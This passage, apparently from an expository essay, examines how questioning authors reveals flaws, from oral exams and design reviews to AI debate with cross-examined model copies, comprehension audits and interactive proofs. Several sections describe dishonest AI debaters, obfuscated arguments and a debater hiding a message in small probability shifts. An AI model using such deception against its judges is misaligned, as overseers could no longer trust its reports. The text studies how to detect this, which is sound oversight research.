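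In *Achieving Acceptable Reliability in Oral Examinations*, Val Wass and colleagues (2003) analysed a British examination for family doctors in which 896 candidates each had two 20-minute sessions, each with a different pair of examiners. Differences between candidates explained 41% of the variation in marks, the topics that came up explained 32%, and examiners and other error explained the rest. The reliability of the marks was 0.65 on a scale where 1 is perfect. They estimated that four such sessions would raise it to 0.78.

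The topics matter so much because an oral examination covers only a small part of the work. An author who happens to be asked about the foundations may look far better than one asked about the wiring.

Noise also limits how closely oral marks can match written ones. If an oral has a reliability of 0.65 and a written paper 0.9, their correlation can't be expected to exceed 0.76 even if both measure the same ability. A low correlation therefore doesn't show that orals reveal a different kind of understanding. In *Oral Versus Written Assessments* (2012), Mark Huxham and colleagues randomly assigned 99 students to answer the same biology questions aloud or on paper, and those who answered aloud scored higher on average. An examiner's follow-up questions may help a student towards the answer, and might help someone defending a flawed plan in the same way.

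Examiners can also reward a candidate's manner of speaking. In *Oral Examinations* (2000), Celia Roberts and colleagues studied recordings of the family doctors' examination and concluded that its unspoken shifts between personal, professional and institutional ways of talking could disadvantage candidates who had trained abroad. Huxham and colleagues, in a much smaller study, found no sign that oral exams put any particular group at a disadvantage. In *The Doctor Fox Lecture* (1973), Donald Naftulin and colleagues had an actor give a fluent but largely meaningless lecture to educators and health professionals, who rated it favourably.

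AI has given universities a new reason to question students about their work. In *Fighting Fire with Fire* (2025), Panos Ipeirotis of New York University reports that students who had handed in polished work often couldn't explain basic choices in it after two follow-up questions. He and a colleague then had an AI voice agent examine 36 students on their projects. Each examination took about 25 minutes, and together they cost $15. In a survey afterwards, 70% agreed that the examination tested their real understanding, and 83% found it more stressful than a written one. The teachers had no independent measure of understanding to compare with the marks.

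A controlled experiment supports the suspicion that finished work can hide a lack of understanding. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin, 2026), 52 programmers completed tasks with an unfamiliar software library. Those who could use an AI assistant scored 50% on a later quiz about the library, compared with 67% for those without one. The quiz was written, so the result supports questioning authors but doesn't show how well examiners question them.

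Examiners of a doctoral thesis have also read it beforehand, unlike the judge in a debate. They ask about passages that worried them and can compare the answers with the text. A judge who hasn't read the work needs an opponent to raise those questions and check the answers.

### Design reviews

David Parnas and David Weiss argued in *Active Design Reviews* (1985) that conventional reviews swamp people with documents and let them approve a design they have barely studied. They instead had designers question the reviewers, using questionnaires that could be answered only by using the design. For example, rather than asking whether the documents list the errors a program can report, a questionnaire might ask the reviewer to list those errors.

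In Parnas and Weiss's method, each reviewer looked only at the aspects of a design that suited their expertise, then met the designers in a group of two to four people. In one of the reviews, reviewers checked whether the designers' stated assumptions were consistent with the functions they had specified, a problem that two specialists might each miss. Parnas and Weiss illustrated the method with flight software for a US Navy aircraft, but they didn't run a controlled comparison.

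Adam Porter, Lawrence Votta and Victor Basili later found, in *Comparing Detection Methods for Software Requirements Inspections* (1995), that graduate students who followed a set procedure for finding particular kinds of fault detected more faults than students who used a checklist or no method. The team meetings afterwards brought no net gain, because teams dropped roughly one previously found fault for each new one they found.

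In a scenario-based evaluation, reviewers look for what would break if one part changed. In the Architecture Tradeoff Analysis Method, developed at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, the people who will use, run and pay for a system write down events it must handle, such as a server failing at the busiest hour. They rank the events, and the architect explains how the design would respond to the most important ones. The evaluators record the risks, along with any decisions that improve one quality but worsen another.

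In *Risk Themes Discovered Through Architecture Evaluations* (2006), Len Bass and colleagues analysed 18 architecture evaluations. Risks from something the designers had left out were twice as common as risks from something they had done. This gives some hope that reviews can catch omissions like the missing safety inspection, but the study counted only the risks that evaluators wrote down, so it doesn't show how many they missed.

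A flaw that reviews missed destroyed the first Ariane 5 rocket in June 1996, about 40 seconds into its flight sequence. According to the inquiry board's report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the rocket's guidance units reused software from Ariane 4. One routine, which had no purpose after lift-off, converted a number related to horizontal speed into a format with a fixed maximum. The number never came near the maximum on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed faster. When the number exceeded the maximum, both guidance units, which ran identical software, shut down, and the rocket veered off course and broke up.

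The software had worked for years and the new trajectory was sound, so the flaw lay in the combination. The reviews missed it because the project partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the guidance unit's requirements. A reviewer who compared the unit with its requirements would have found nothing wrong. The engineers had also justified leaving the number unprotected by arguing that physical limits or a wide safety margin would keep it small. The board recommended that future reviews examine the substance of such arguments instead of checking that somebody had made them. The reviewers would have exposed the flaw if they had insisted on a calculation of the largest value the number could take on the new trajectory.

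### Questioning a saved copy

A person under questioning remembers earlier answers and can guess where the next question leads. An AI author need not have that advantage, because the opponent can question separate copies of it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that, with a language model, this only requires running the same model again with previous messages of the debate removed from its context.

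Barnes and colleagues describe a physics debate about an iceberg that contains a large air bubble and floats in a full tub. The dishonest debater claims that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower, its displacement increases, and water spills over. "Displacement" could mean the water displaced by the ice alone or by the ice together with the air below the waterline. The ice alone does displace more water after it sinks, but water spills only if the total increases.

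As with the prime that was counted twice, an opponent who attacks either half of the argument will hear whatever makes that half true. The opponent therefore asks a copy of the debater, saved when it made the claim, whether "displacement" includes the air. The copy doesn't know which half is under attack, and has these options:

- If it answers "only the ice", the opponent attacks the step from greater displacement to spilling.
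- If it answers "ice and air", the opponent attacks the claim that displacement increases, since the air has left.
- If different copies give different answers, the opponent quotes both.
- If it refuses to say, the opponent quotes the refusal as evidence of evasion.

The same kind of question would expose an author who gives "finished" two meanings in the construction plan.

The rules limit each question and answer to 200 characters. The judge sees only the exchanges a debater quotes, so the rest take none of the judge's time. The opponent may ask the same question about ten times and choose which answer to quote. If the copies answer one way 80% of the time and the other way 20%, ten attempts will produce both answers 89% of the time. But if an honest author's copies misspeak 5% of the time, ten attempts will include at least one slip 40% of the time. A fairer rule would show the judge all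 ten answers.

People can't be copied, so Barnes and colleagues proposed that each debater have a partner who waits outside. If the opponent suspects that a debater has changed the meaning of a word, the debater's partner comes in, sees the debate only up to the original statement, and answers the same question the debater was asked. The opponent's partner then guesses which answer came from the debater's partner, and a correct guess wins the debate for the opponent's team. A reader of the proposal noted that a team that expects to lose could call for this test without evidence and still win half the time. Barnes and colleagues had not tried the method.

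They reported that questioning copies of the debaters seemed to help in several practical examples, but gave no accuracy figures. They also suspected that the game might have no stable best strategy, because each copy has to agree with its own side's copies while staying unpredictable to the opponent's. Without a stable best strategy, AI training could behave strangely.

For a large work, questioning separate copies is most useful on points the text doesn't settle. The judge can check whether the housekeeper was astonished in chapter 38 by reading the chapter. But the text may not show what the author meant by "finished" or assumed about the weather, and separate copies can be pressed for specific answers on both.

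### Why copies extend the reach to NEXP

A debate without copies can't settle questions beyond PSPACE, the class of questions a computer could answer with a modest amount of memory. Because the judge reads a transcript of limited length, a computer could work out who would win with perfect play by trying every possible continuation in turn, using about as much memory as the transcript takes up. Barnes and colleagues conclude that cross-examination raises the limit to NEXP, the class of questions whose "yes" answers have evidence, possibly exponentially long, that a computer could check.

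An example is a network of 2³⁰⁰ points, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, in which a short rule determines which points have a link. The author claims that three colours are enough to colour every point so that linked points always differ. Nobody could write such a colouring down, but the debate can still test the claim:

1. The opponent names two linked points.
2. One copy of the author gives the colour of the first point, and another copy gives the colour of the second. Neither hears the other's question.
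3. The judge checks that the rule links the points and that the colours differ.

If a valid colouring exists, an honest author's copies all use the same one, so no pair of points exposes them. If none exists, any fixed set of answers must give some linked pair the same colour, and an opponent who can predict the copies' answers names that pair. Repeated questions also expose copies that answer at random. The two points in some linked pair must have the same most likely colour, and each copy gives that colour at least a third of the time, so their answers match at least one time in nine.

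A single author who heard both questions would name two different colours. Separating the copies forces them to answer as if from an enormous document that the author fixed in advance. László Babai, Lance Fortnow and Carsten Lund proved in 1991 that a judge who questions two separated witnesses can decide every problem in NEXP without an opponent.

The result assumes an opponent with unlimited computing power. Real opponents lack it, and questioning copies of a debater does not stop the obfuscated arguments that Barnes and Christiano later described. Barnes had run into this problem while playing both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. She knew one answer was wrong because it would allow a perpetual-motion machine, but she couldn't find the mistake in the argument for it, and her dishonest debater could have answered every question consistently.

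### What cross-examined models reveal

Experiments on language models have tested a simpler version, in which one model questions another about a factual claim. In *LM vs LM* (2023), the examiner asked six or seven questions on average, often rephrasing an earlier question or breaking the claim into smaller claims. It detected false claims better than earlier methods did on four sets of questions, but never reached a clear decision on 9% to 15% of the claims. Some false claims went undetected, possibly because the questioned model had a set of false beliefs that were consistent with one another.

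*Cross-Examiner* (2025) automates asking about the same fact from another direction. The program extracts simple statements, such as who did what, from a model's explanation of an answer and turns them into yes-or-no questions. It then compares the model's replies with those its explanation implies. A mismatch shows that the explanation is inconsistent, but the original answer may still be right.

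An author can also answer every question accurately and still slant what the judge learns. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* analyses a debater who has to report many probabilities and shifts each one by too little for the judge to detect. The verdict stays correct, but the shifts can carry a hidden message, and the amount of information in it can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. The proposed remedy is for the opponent to look for small discrepancies that persist over many rounds.

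### Auditing what the authors understand

In 2026, proposals appeared for questioning the people responsible for AI-written work. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, suggest that independent auditors inside AI companies pick individual pieces of research or code and question whoever directed the work. They compare the meeting to a thesis defense or a design review. It would work as follows:

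1. The auditors study the piece and prepare their questions without telling the team.
2. They give the team too little notice to cram.
3. In a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, the team explains what the piece does, why they designed it that way, how it fails and what it depends on. They may use AI to find and display material, but not to answer.
4. The auditors grade what the team understood when it approved the work. They ignore fluency and confidence, and make allowance for anxiety, disability and language.
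5. If the team fails, the company pauses every release that depends on the piece until the team has closed the gap. Individuals face no penalty.

The standard requires a thorough understanding of the design, the code and the process, and reasonable familiarity with the results. It doesn't require anyone to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since nobody can fully explain that.

Bodkin and colleagues support their case with data from open-source AI projects. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the median amount of code that regular contributors submitted rose by 183%. Human reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of the earlier rate on changes that showed signs of AI use, and to 46% on other changes. The drop suggests, but doesn't prove, that reviewers paid less attention.

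If a quarter of a company's projects would fail an audit, 17 randomly chosen audits would have a 99% chance of catching at least one. If 5% would fail, it would take 90 audits to have the same chance. Nobody has tried the audits in practice, and the grading standards are untested.

The rules require only that each important question has at least one team member who can answer it. The crane conflict could go unnoticed if one engineer understands step 12, another understands step 241, and no auditor asks a question that involves both. The auditors have a reason to ask such questions, because they must assess how the components work together. But the team answers in one room, so the auditors can't compare separate answers as an opponent can with copies of an AI.

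### Questioning one model without an opponent

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) treats a conversation between a person and one AI model as a series of tests. In its example, which resembles the crane conflict, a model proposes a conference schedule and claims that it has no clashes. The organiser asks whether a speaker, Lee, can attend both of her sessions, and the model has to cite the two entries. One runs from 10:00 to 10:30 and the other from 10:15 to 10:45, so the claim is false.

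The organiser rejects the schedule after one failed check but accepts it only after many passes. They list every requirement before the conversation starts and pick checks from the list at random, so the model can't steer them away from a clash. A pass adds more evidence if a false claim was more likely to fail that check, with an allowance for the organiser's own mistakes. The organiser accepts the schedule once the evidence reaches a threshold fixed in advance. If the assumptions hold, the chance of accepting a false claim stays below the chosen limit, whatever the model says.

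The method saves little work when a flaw is rare. With 200 requirements and one clash, each check has a 1 in 200 chance of catching the clash, so the organiser needs about 600 passes to keep the risk of accepting a bad schedule to 5%. Reading the whole list once would be quicker. If the organiser also got one check in a hundred wrong, and any mistake could lead to rejection, a sound schedule would be guaranteed only about a 0.2% chance of being accepted. An opponent who has read the schedule can point straight to Lee's two sessions.

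Random checks work much better when each one tests the whole claim. To check a large matrix multiplication, a person can multiply both sides of the claimed equation by a random column of zeros and ones and compare the results, which exposes a wrong product at least half the time. Five such checks together miss a wrong product at most about 3% of the time. In an example with assumed rates of human error, Zhang and colleagues show that five of these checks meet a 5% limit on false acceptance, while multiplying the matrices once by hand does not. The construction plan would need an equivalent test that can detect a flaw anywhere in its 300 steps.

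Their experiments used a second AI model in place of the person, on difficult science and general-knowledge questions. The answers that the checking model accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for only some pairs of models. Because no people took part, the results don't show how reliably a person would carry out the checks.

### From a fluent author to a sound artifact

Suppose that one plan in five is flawed, and that 80% of sound plans pass an oral defense but only 50% of flawed plans do. After a pass, the chance that the plan is flawed falls from 20% to 14%. After a failure, it rises to 38%. Nobody has measured these rates for large works, but how much reviewers can infer from the result depends on the difference between them.

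An author may defend a flawed plan fluently. The Ariane engineers could justify their decision, but the justification was wrong. An author may also know about a flaw and lie consistently, or have learned to speak well about work of any quality. Questions about the whole work reduce these risks because they are harder to answer from a script, but an author can't report a consequence they never considered.

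A poor defense often doesn't mean the work is flawed, either. A nervous author may explain a sound plan badly, and a team may maintain a reliable program years after the people who wrote it have left. Ipeirotis's students had handed in good work that they couldn't explain. AI-written code may pass every test even if the person who approved it doesn't understand it. A failed defense is a reason to inspect the work more closely and to ask who will repair it, since a person who can't explain a program will struggle to fix it.

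Answers are strongest as evidence when the judge can check them against the work itself. Suppose the judge asks the author of the construction plan what depends on the cellar pumps, and the author answers, "Nothing, at weekends." The opponent can then point to step 147, which stores the switchgear in the cellar for ten days, including a weekend. The judge can read that step instead of having to decide whether the author sounds competent.
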